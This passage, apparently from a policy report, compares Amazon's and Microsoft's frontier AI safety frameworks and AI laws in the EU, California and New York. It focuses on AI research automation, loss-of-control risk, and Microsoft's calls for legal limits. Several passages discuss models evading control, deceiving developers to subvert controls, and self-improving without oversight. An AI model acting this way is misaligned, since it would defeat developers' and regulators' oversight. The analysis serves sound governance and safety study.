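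Microsoft's definition also includes the words "when deployed". If deployment means release to customers, the category leaves out a model that evades control while Microsoft's own researchers use it.

The new category has little practical effect for now because Microsoft has not defined risk levels for it. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for loss of control before deployment and how much of the risk to accept. Elsewhere in the framework, it promises to score each model from low to critical in every category, but without thresholds for this one, evaluators have no basis for giving the high score that would trigger further review. Microsoft's general promise to pause for a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate would still apply, because it does not depend on a score.

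Harmful manipulation, the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs at scale, has no levels either, although Microsoft does forbid customers to use its generative AI services to intentionally misinform or manipulate people. Listing a risk before anyone can measure it well is defensible, and more honest than inventing thresholds, but the two additions can't yet be counted as working safeguards.

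In the 2026 edition, Microsoft also deleted an example of a safeguard that would have suited the new category. The 2025 edition listed automated monitoring of "chain-of-thought outputs" as one way Microsoft might watch a model in use. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and reading it is one way to catch a model that is planning to deceive someone. Microsoft may still do this monitoring. The only change log entry that could cover the deletion is a general one for edits made for "clarity and transparency".

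### Which models Microsoft screens

Under the 2025 edition, Microsoft screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or that it expected might have them. It defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one of six general abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. It also screened any model whose pre-training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but it called the link between computing power and performance imperfect and planned to revisit this threshold as training became more efficient.

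Microsoft has since dropped both triggers and now relies on the scope of the laws and its rule on large fine-tunes. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model is covered, because a legal definition does not depend on what Microsoft's teams hoped to build. The legal scope also includes models that the old compute trigger missed, since the EU AI Act's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure.

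However, a smaller model built for AI research could now go unscreened. Suppose Microsoft planned to train one with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and expected a large advance in software engineering. Under the 2025 edition, Microsoft would have had to screen the model because of that expectation alone. Under the current edition, it would have to do so only if regulators brought the model within scope despite its size, or if the model came from a large enough fine-tune. Microsoft could easily have kept its 2025 trigger alongside the legal ones.

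### When Microsoft tests again

The 2025 edition required Microsoft to repeat its deeper capability assessment at least every six months. Microsoft now repeats it only when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially. This saves effort, since retesting an unchanged model will often produce the same result.

Microsoft still screens models every six months for gains from new tools and fine-tuning, but the general benchmarks it uses could miss an improvement specific to AI research. The new rule for deeper assessments refers only to a "deployed model", so the six-monthly screening might be the only scheduled retest for a model that Microsoft used only internally.

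In the 2026 revision, Microsoft added a screening after post-training. This makes early detection more likely because developers now teach models much of their skill at reasoning and using tools at that stage. The 2025 edition had no separate check there, although Microsoft would have screened the finished model before deployment.

Microsoft can now wait longer between framework reviews, up to twelve months, so it does not have to reconsider its autonomy levels until February 2027. The 30-day publication rule is a clear improvement on "where appropriate", which would have let Microsoft change its practices without telling anyone. But Microsoft still decides which revisions are material.

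### What Microsoft published about MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI, the division that builds the MAI models, introduced MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026 as its flagship reasoning model. The *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has no autonomy rating. Several fields contain only a note that the provider has not supplied the information, and for safety tests the card refers readers to a technical paper.

That paper, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), gives no autonomy rating in its sections on safety evaluation and red teaming either. In the section on independent red teaming, Microsoft AI writes that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release". This is the closest thing to an explanation for the missing rating, and it implies that Microsoft did not carry out a deeper capability assessment, or at least did not consider such an assessment part of the release.

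In other safety testing, Microsoft AI's internal red teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 policy areas, usually trying to get a forbidden answer over five to ten turns of conversation. They did not test the model's use of tools as an agent, which the company had placed out of scope. Research automation depends on such tool use, because a model has to run code and act on the results. Microsoft AI had trained a specialist version of the model for coding with tools, so the ability was an important part of the product.

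The paper's coding results give a rough idea of the model's autonomy. MAI-Thinking-1 solved 52.8% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software engineering problems. Microsoft AI describes this as approaching the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. A model can reach Microsoft's high level in two ways. One is to complete "the vast majority of coding tasks" as well as an expert, which a model that fails almost half of these tasks probably cannot do. The other is to complete several days of general work, and the score is weaker evidence about that.

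The result may also understate the model's capabilities. For SWE-Bench Pro, Microsoft AI used a very simple program that let the model run commands and replace text in files. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it falls short of the elicitation Microsoft promises for a deeper capability assessment.

Some of the paper's other benchmarks are probably too easy to qualify for screening under Microsoft's 70% rule. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 87.7% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

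One test in the paper comes close to AI research. Microsoft AI measured how well the base model, before reinforcement learning, could predict the source code of YOLO, the company's own software for training large models. The score, in bits per byte, is the average amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions, so lower is better. Microsoft's base model scored 0.2441, behind DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 0.2401 but ahead of the other four models tested. This suggests the model had learned a lot about how such software works. But predicting existing code is much easier than improving it, so the result could not support an autonomy rating by itself.

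Microsoft later gave customers a more direct warning. In its catalogue entry for *MAI-Thinking-1*, the company says it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous use on untrusted outside content without human oversight or controls in the surrounding software. The warning does not indicate how autonomous the model is.

The safety sections do not include a test for loss of control either. The paper's two honesty benchmarks, TruthfulQA and LongFact, mainly measure whether answers are factually correct. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says that Microsoft AI's models "must remain subordinate technologies under human control". A test of whether the model would accept correction or shutdown would have been good evidence of whether it meets that aim.

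### Was MAI-Thinking-1 in scope?

Microsoft may not have been obliged to screen MAI-Thinking-1 at all. The answer depends partly on how much computing its training took, which outsiders can estimate with a common rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

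MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion for any one token, because many of its layers send each token to just 8 of 512 specialised sub-networks, called experts. The estimate should therefore use the smaller number. Microsoft AI pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens. It then used another 3.55 trillion in mid-training, which put more weight on science and mathematics and extended the length of text the model could handle.

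| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion | 6.25 × 10²⁴ |
| Mid-training | 6 × 34.7 billion × 3.55 trillion | 0.74 × 10²⁴ |
| Total before reinforcement learning | | 6.99 × 10²⁴ |

The true figure is somewhat higher, because the rule leaves out some computation, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. Using all 962 billion parameters by mistake would give about 1.9 × 10²⁶, which is above every threshold discussed here.

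| Trigger | Threshold in operations | Did MAI-Thinking-1 reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's 2025 compute trigger | 10²⁶ in pre-training | No, it used about 6% of this |
| EU AI Act, through the 2026 edition | 10²⁵ | Not before reinforcement learning, when it was at about 70% |
| California and New York, through the 2026 edition | 10²⁶ | Almost certainly not, at about 7% before reinforcement learning |
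| Microsoft's 2026 fine-tuning rule | A third of the base model's compute, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Only if reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning and used this much |

The 2025 edition would also have covered the model if Microsoft had aimed for or expected frontier capabilities. It probably did neither, given how it defined those capabilities. Microsoft AI wanted a model that was competitive with others of its size, and it acknowledges that the result "does not lead the field". It makes a bolder claim on its product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, where it calls the model "frontier-class", but only within its tier.

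Under the 2026 edition, the one in force, the answer depends on whether reinforcement learning took the model past the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so this stage counts. To cross it, reinforcement learning would have had to add about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 43% of the compute used in all earlier training.

Reinforcement learning could have added that much computation. Microsoft AI reports 51 hours of overhead, a tenth of the total pre-training time, which suggests that pre-training lasted about three weeks. At the same speed, the same cluster could have done another 3 × 10²⁴ operations in about ten days. Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three specialist versions of the model, in runs of thousands of steps. But reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently, and the amount of computation depends on how long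 the runs took as well as the number of steps. The estimate supports only the conclusion that MAI-Thinking-1 was below the EU threshold before reinforcement learning and could have ended up on either side of it.

Microsoft's fine-tuning rule could have brought the model into scope slightly earlier, at a total of about 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations, if the rule is read literally, because reinforcement learning is further training of a base model that Microsoft built. But Microsoft probably wrote the rule for heavy retraining of a finished model, since it lists post-training separately as a normal stage of development.

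If MAI-Thinking-1 was out of scope, the missing rating is consistent with Microsoft's framework. If it was in scope, Microsoft had to screen it but not necessarily rate it. A sentence in the model card giving the total training compute and the result of any screening would have shown whether the framework required a rating.

### The models of November 2026

On 17 November, Microsoft announced seven more models in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI Code 2 is the most relevant to AI research. Microsoft AI says it reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, describes it as suited to deep debugging and to changes across many files or a whole code repository.

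Microsoft AI's announcement, GitHub's release notice, a software directory and the press coverage of the launch reviewed here contain no autonomy ratings for any of the seven models. Ratings may exist elsewhere, such as in the models' own cards. Microsoft's framework sets no deadline for publishing them.

A rating would be more informative for MAI Code 2 than for MAI-Thinking-1, because a model can reach Microsoft's high level on coding ability alone. MAI Code 2 nearly matches a leading rival, which makes a high rating a real possibility but does not prove that the model codes as well as an expert.

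Some evidence suggests that MAI Code 2 is weaker at very long tasks. According to TrustList's directory page *MAI Code 2* (2026), Microsoft says it has not yet tuned the model for scientific research or "very long-horizon agent work". TrustList also reports that Microsoft ran its benchmarks without subagents, which are extra copies of the model that work on parts of a task. A deeper capability assessment might use subagents, so the published scores may understate what the model can do.

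A model reaches the critical level only if it can automate AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs", so the new models' low price is relevant. Microsoft AI markets them partly by promising that customers can afford to run agents around the clock. If a later MAI model could do all of the research, cost would probably not keep it below the critical level.

MAI Code 2 also shows a problem with Microsoft's 2025 definition of frontier capabilities. A model with 98% of a rival's coding quality is not a jump beyond the frontier, so under that definition it might never have received a deeper assessment, however capable both models were. The current edition does not define "frontier capabilities", so Microsoft could choose a fixed standard, which would suit the autonomy levels better.

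Another Microsoft model, Decision-1.1, shows how the rule on fine-tuning other companies' models might work. It automates decisions in software systems, and Microsoft built it on a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, according to *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026), a Taiwanese news report by 商傳媒. About 4 billion of those parameters are active for each token, as the "A4" in the base model's name indicates.

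If Microsoft did not know how much computing Google had used and applied the default figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, Microsoft would have to fine-tune the model on about 139 trillion tokens before screening was required. That is roughly four times as many as it used to train the base model for MAI-Thinking-1. The default makes more sense for the "third-party frontier models" Microsoft wrote it for. Under the default, fine-tuning a small model would almost never trigger screening, even if it was extensive enough to change what the model could do.

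## What the law requires, and the limits Microsoft proposes

Microsoft now uses laws from the European Union, California and New York to decide which models to screen. These laws also specify what developers of the most capable models must write in their frameworks. None of them treats AI research automation as a risk in its own right, although the EU's rules treat it as a possible cause of one.

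### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", regardless of the companies' revenue. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the company's duties can begin while the model is still in training.

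The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they are meeting these duties. Amazon and Microsoft both signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must prove its compliance by other means.

In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to assess every covered model for four risks: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter also lists AI research automation among the capabilities that signatories must consider when they look for further systemic risks. It describes AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible cause of loss of control.

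Microsoft's 2026 definition of loss of control closely resembles the Code's. But Microsoft kept AI research under advanced autonomy, so its framework lacks the Code's link between automated research and loss of control.

Signatories must write a framework that sets measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that none of their models has reached. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier. Amazon's threshold for AI research would be hard to present as a measurable tier, and Amazon doesn't forecast when its models will reach it. However, these requirements would apply to AI research only if Amazon identified it as a systemic risk or covered it under the risk of loss of control.

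The Commission's AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model before it goes on the market. The public may see only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The rules on internal use are less clear. The Code covers a model's whole life cycle, including development before release, and requires security measures against sabotage by the model itself. But the Act's preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exempts a model used only for research. The better reading is that research becomes essential to a product once the company relies on that research to build the next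 model it sells, but a regulator might have to establish this in a dispute.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly those covering high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, not these duties. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Amazon, the maximum would be about $19 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of about $638 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

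### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the law's most demanding duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

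The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

AI research automation is not on this list, and it fits the definition poorly. If an automated researcher built a dangerous model that later caused a disaster, the incident would involve that model, and the harm from the research would be hard to isolate. The law would more easily cover an automated researcher that evaded its developer's control.

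SB 53 is more useful on internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they govern internal use, assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and secure unreleased weights. The statute mentions the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. These duties apply whether or not a company plans a release, so they cover internal use before any release, which Amazon's framework never discusses.

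Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review notes that such incidents include a model deceiving its developer in a way that subverts controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have to report a model that hid its behaviour while doing research, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

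SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override state laws with federal legislation, but it had stalled on a comprehensive AI bill as of 8 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Microsoft Urges Federal AI Oversight, Warning Tech Is 'Evading Human Control'* (2026).

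### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came closer to covering automated research before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to it. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to test whether someone could use a frontier model to create another one in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

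The final act largely follows California's law, which contains neither rule. The act uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and relies on published frameworks and incident reports. New York has a stricter deadline of 72 hours for developers to report a safety incident, and higher penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also has a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

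| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research automation | A capability to consider and a possible cause of loss of control | Not named | Not named in the final act |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million |
| Internal use | Included in the life cycle, with an exception for purely internal processes | Framework and regular risk summaries must cover it | Largely as in California |
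| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Do the laws cover Amazon's and Microsoft's models?

Both companies earn far more than $500 million a year, so whether the laws apply to them depends on how much computing power they use to train their models. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 had used about 7 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning. That further training could have taken it past the EU threshold, but almost certainly not past the American ones.

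Whether Amazon's Ergo crosses the compute thresholds depends on how many tokens it was trained on and how many of its 598 billion parameters it used for each one. Suppose Amazon trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens, the number Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1 before reinforcement learning. If Ergo used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over every threshold. If it used a tenth of them, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over only the EU threshold. Releasing the weights would not exempt Ergo from the EU's main duties, because the Act's allowances for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

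Starting a large enough training run brings a company under California's law, so the law can also apply before the public knows about the model. Microsoft's framework refers to all three laws, which suggests that the company expects to build a covered model even if it has not done so yet.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

When Amazon and Microsoft wrote their first frameworks, no law required AI developers to have such a policy or follow it. A company that broke a promise in its framework would mainly have damaged its reputation, though a customer or consumer regulator might have claimed that it had misled people.

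SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own rules or makes a materially false statement about following them. The state can therefore enforce the developer's published rules without writing a detailed standard for every danger.

This could give legal force to the AI research category even though the statute does not name it. Suppose Amazon's framework were its official one under SB 53, and tests showed that one of Amazon's covered models could replace human researchers. If Amazon then launched the model without the leadership approval it promises, it would have violated its own framework. The attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that automated research was a catastrophic risk.

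The law can only enforce what the company has promised. Amazon promises to apply "appropriate" safeguards, so a court would have to decide what was appropriate. It does not promise to require approval before internal use, so using a model internally without approval would not break its commitments. If Amazon is a large frontier developer, SB 53 would require its framework to address internal use, so the February 2025 text would not be enough by itself.

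A company can also meet its legal duties in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California and still maintains its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. This lets a company make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy without risking a penalty under the compliance framework, but readers have to know which document is binding.

Enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. A firm that commits to retesting after "material" changes can defend itself against a claimed breach more easily than one that commits to retesting every six months. Microsoft made this kind of change when it rewrote its framework to match the laws, although that does not show that fear of penalties was the reason. SB 53 limits the problem by listing subjects every framework must cover and requiring developers to publish and explain material changes within 30 days.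 It does not stop a developer from narrowing what its thresholds cover or weakening its safeguards.

Regulators also need to find out when a company has broken a promise. According to National Law Review, SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety risks or violations, and requires large developers to maintain an anonymous reporting channel. Both provisions are especially relevant to automated research, because customers would not see it and the evidence may be available only to staff.

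In Europe, the route to a penalty is less direct. A signatory that ignores its framework fails to honour the Code, which weakens its claim to comply with the AI Act. The Commission can then investigate and fine the company for breaching the Act itself. For a company of Amazon's size, the possible fine is thousands of times larger than California's, but the Commission must show that the company breached a legal duty as well as its own policy.

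### What Microsoft asks governments to do

Microsoft now wants governments to regulate AI research automation directly. Its president, Brad Smith, published a blog post and the policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* on 8 December 2026, and asked Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. The plan includes mandatory government tests of the most advanced models, legal limits on dangerous capabilities, identity checks on cloud customers, better incident response and international cooperation.

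Microsoft explains its concern about automated research more fully in the paper than in its framework. The paper describes "autonomous recursive self-improvement" as a process in which AI drives successive rounds of building more capable AI without meaningful human oversight. Microsoft did not mention this concern about oversight when it listed advanced autonomy as a high-risk capability.

The paper's summary presents its "graduated boundaries" as a general principle. They tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increase, but the summary does not assign numbers or test scores to them. The boundaries are loosest for human-directed, AI-assisted research, whose benefits Microsoft wants to preserve, and strictest for recursive self-improvement without meaningful oversight. A regulator would still have to decide where between the two each restriction should begin.

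Microsoft does give a sequence of measures for other AI capabilities that might become too consequential for private companies to control alone. Governments would first ask for more information, testing, safeguards and monitoring, and set conditions on deployment. If necessary, they could then restrict access to computing power or permit "stronger public control". The same sequence would suit automated research, because every measure except the deployment conditions can apply before a release.

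Smith's blog post is more definite than the paper's summary about what the law should prohibit. The summary calls for an evidence-based conversation about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, Smith names two uses in the post that private companies should not be allowed to pursue: AI designed to break encryption, and autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited compute.

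The words "unlimited compute" make the proposed ban hard to interpret. Every company has a finite number of chips, so a literal reading would prohibit nothing. Smith probably means self-improvement without a legal cap on computing power, and a ban on that would still allow small, contained experiments. Constantin reports that Smith also wants lawmakers to consider limiting how much compute private companies can use at the absolute frontier. Such a limit would be easier to check than the quality of human oversight, because large data centres are hard to hide. But it would also restrict human-led research, unless the law distinguished that from automated research.

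Smith went further in a television interview, suggesting that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful compute might belong in a national laboratory instead of at Microsoft, AWS or Anthropic. ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026) similarly reports that he raised the possibility of moving some of the riskiest research to government laboratories. Those laboratories would still need people who could understand the research and stop it.

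### Who would enforce the limits

The paper's summary assigns these responsibilities to "governments". According to Focal News, Smith wants a new federal agency with enough money and expertise to oversee AI safety, and the executive branch would gain authority to delay, halt or suspend unsafe models. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* that Microsoft has not named the agency that could halt releases. Both accounts can be true if the agency does not exist yet.

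The US government has already intervened without such a law. According to Focal News, Smith said the White House used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable because it had no other way to do so. He wants any process for halting a model to be transparent and subject to court review. Such a process would protect companies more than informal pressure does, though a court challenge could delay an urgent decision.

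The power to stop releases would not be enough to enforce boundaries on research, because research can continue without a release. The regulator would also need to know what AI systems were doing inside the company, how much computing power they had, and who could stop them. Microsoft's paper includes some suitable tools. It says every AI agent should have a distinct identity, an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task, with records that outsiders can verify. High-consequence systems would also have a safety brake, outside their control, that could pause, isolate or terminate them.

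The identity checks on cloud customers address a different route to automated research. Someone who stole a capable model, or downloaded an open one, would still need a great deal of computing power to do frontier research with it. Microsoft wants cloud providers to find out who is obtaining frontier-scale compute and who ultimately controls it. Microsoft and Amazon, as large cloud providers, would both have to carry out these checks, but the checks would do less to restrain their own researchers, who already have the chips.

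### The proposal and Microsoft's critical level

The critical level in Microsoft's framework depends on what a model can do, while the boundaries proposed in its policy paper also depend on how people supervise the research.

| | Critical level in Microsoft's framework | Proposal in *AI Safety Can't Wait* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | Whether a model can automate the entire AI research pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs | How autonomous, capable and risky the research is |
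| Human oversight | Does not affect the rating | Separates AI-assisted research from recursive self-improvement |
| Partial automation | No separate level for AI research | Stronger safeguards as autonomy increases |
| Cost | Part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
| Consequence | Further review, mitigations and possibly a pause | Legal safeguards and limits |
| Final decision | Microsoft's executives | Governments |

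In a hypothetical laboratory, AI does nine-tenths of the research, while people still choose the projects and approve each new model. Its model could not be rated critical on Microsoft's scale, because it does not automate the entire pipeline. Under the proposal, the laboratory might already need stronger safeguards. If the staff then began approving everything without understanding it, the model's rating would stay the same, but the laboratory would move closer to the legal limit.

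The framework can also be stricter than the proposal. It treats a model that could fully automate AI research at low cost as critical, even if the developer has never used it that way. Under the proposal, the developer could keep such a model for human-directed research, subject to whatever safeguards the law required. It makes sense to assess both the model's capability, which indicates what could go wrong, and human oversight, which indicates how likely people are to notice.

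The word "meaningful" makes the proposed test hard to apply. A person who signs off on hundreds of AI-designed experiments a day oversees them only nominally. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson addresses this problem by asking how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A usable law would need the kind of evidence that Chan and colleagues recommend collecting, such as how researchers spend their time.

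Microsoft could apply its own idea without a new law by adding intermediate levels for AI research to its framework at the next review and requiring approval before it uses highly autonomous systems internally. Smith has responded to the wider complaint by saying that companies competing for customers cannot regulate themselves effectively, ABC News reports. This is a good reason to want binding limits, since a company that slowed its research alone could fall behind its rivals, but a weaker reason to leave out intermediate levels, which would require little of Microsoft until a model reached one.

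### How people responded

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, welcomed Smith's post. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, quotes her as seeing broad consensus for mandatory testing, meaningful human oversight and bipartisan federal legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to limit recursive self-improvement but would go further than Smith. Amodei's proposals include a waiting period before certain deployments, evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, and slower frontier development.

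Embedded evaluators could see internal research that pre-release testing would miss, which would address a weakness in Microsoft's plan. OpenAI supports capability thresholds and independent testing, but Giella describes it as more cautious than Anthropic about letting the government block deployment. The three companies therefore agree more about testing than about who should be able to block deployment.

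Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses Microsoft of double standards and of "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft's record on AI research gives the charge of double standards some support. The company calls for graduated boundaries in law, but its own framework has no intermediate level for AI research, and it treated structured tests of dangerous capabilities as out of scope when it released MAI-Thinking-1.

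The complaint about smaller rivals is less convincing for government testing. Mills reports that the requirement would apply only at what Microsoft calls "the true frontier", exempting open-weight models and models below that level so that smaller developers would not face rules they lack the resources to meet. The exemptions could also benefit Microsoft, which acknowledged that MAI-Thinking-1 did not lead the field. A similar model would probably avoid the tests that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models would face.

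The exemption for open weights is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one. The best argument for the exemption is that open models usually trail the frontier, so regulators would already have seen similar capabilities in closed models. That argument would fail if a company released the weights of a frontier model.

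Tom Northrup, a Microsoft architect who founded Human First AI, told Giella that laws for technology giants won't protect a company unless a human is in command of what its AI may do. A legal limit on autonomous research would also depend on having a human in command, since regulators could not watch every experiment themselves.

Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic Caucus, is preparing a separate AI safety bill with a "kill switch", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026). A switch that stops a running system could help if an automated researcher ignored instructions, but it would help less if the system followed instructions and the company did not want to stop.

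Amazon said publicly in September that models should be released when they are ready and safe. That position is broadly consistent with testing before release, but it leaves open whether Amazon would accept legal limits on its internal research. The answer matters to Amazon because its cloud business would have to check its largest customers, and Smith named AWS among the companies that might have to give up the most powerful compute to a national laboratory. However, Ergo would be exempt from the government tests that Microsoft proposes because its weights are open.

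## How the two frameworks would treat the same model

Suppose Amazon and Microsoft had each built the same two hypothetical models. Model A does several days of software work unaided and writes most of its developer's code, but people choose the research projects and interpret the results. Model B runs the whole process, from choosing ideas to releasing the finished model, at a small fraction of the cost of a human research staff.

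### Model A: most of the code, but not the research decisions

If the laws that Microsoft's framework refers to covered Model A, Microsoft would screen it. Strong results in coding and planning would lead to a deeper capability assessment, and the model would get a high rating because it can work alone for days. Microsoft would then have to tighten security, add mitigations, test the model again and get its Executive Officers' approval before release.

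The retest would be the difficult part, because Microsoft could release Model A only with a rating of medium or lower. The autonomy levels describe only ability, so limits on what the model may do without permission might not lower its rating.

At Amazon, Model A would be below the AI research threshold because it has not replaced the people who choose the research. Amazon would add no safeguards under this category, and the model would go through an ordinary launch review.

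Model A might still meet Amazon's cyber threshold, because a model that can program for days may also be good at finding security flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI developers, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. If Model A had similar skills, Amazon would have to stop customers from using it for hacking, but Amazon's own researchers could keep using it to build the next model.

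Microsoft's treatment of Model A is more useful because its reviewers would see the model while human researchers still understood the work well enough to set up good oversight. This is partly by accident, since they would examine the model for its ability to do days of general work, even if it had no knowledge of AI research.

### Model B, with no weapon in view

Model B would easily reach Microsoft's critical level because it automates the entire pipeline cheaply. Microsoft's evaluators would not need to consider what kind of models it might build.

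Amazon's evaluators would consider whether the models built with Model B pose a severe risk, because the threshold refers to frontier models "that will pose severe risk". Suppose Amazon used Model B only to build better translation and customer-service models, removed material on pathogens and hacking from their training data, and found that each one fell below Amazon's weapons and cyber thresholds. An evaluator could then say that nobody had shown a severe risk.

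Model B still crosses the threshold on the better reading of Amazon's framework, because the threshold depends on what a model is capable of, and weapons and cyberattacks are only examples of severe risk. The evaluator would still have to name another severe risk, because the framework lists no others.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, suggest several. They argue that automated AI research is not tied to one path to harm and could worsen the concentration of power, loss of control and other risks from misaligned AI. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they estimate the expected harm of each type of attack:

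expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues then compare the total with and without AI. This formula can't be applied to Model B, because its ordinary work involves no attack. For AI research, they therefore measure the rate of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a model breaks that trend. Model B would probably qualify whatever it was building. Model A could also qualify if it sped up the human researchers enough.

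Amazon could remove most of the doubt by ending its threshold definition after the words "frontier models". Evaluators would then only need to show that a model can do the work.

### If the models never leave the company

| | Model A at Amazon | Model B at Amazon | Model A at Microsoft | Model B at Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result | Below the threshold | Over the threshold, on the better reading | High | Critical |
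| Before a public release | Ordinary launch review | Safeguards, a retest and leaders' approval | Mitigations, a retest and executives' approval | As for Model A, with the strictest security |
| If only staff use it | Testing during training | Report to leaders, protection of the weights and, in principle, safeguards against misuse | Protection of the weights and screening every six months | As for Model A, with the strictest security |
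| Approval before internal use | Not required | Not clearly required | Not clearly required | Not clearly required |
| Promise to pause development | None | None | Yes, if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate the risk | Yes, on the same condition |

Suppose Amazon discovered Model B's abilities during training and had no plans to sell the model. Once engineers had protected the weights, Model B could start designing its successor. Amazon would test the successor during training too, but models could keep designing their successors for several generations before anyone clearly had to approve a model's work.

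At Microsoft, core researchers could keep their access to Model B's weights. Unless Microsoft counted internal use as deployment, only its promise to pause could stop them from using the model to build a successor.

### Whether the safeguards fit the risk

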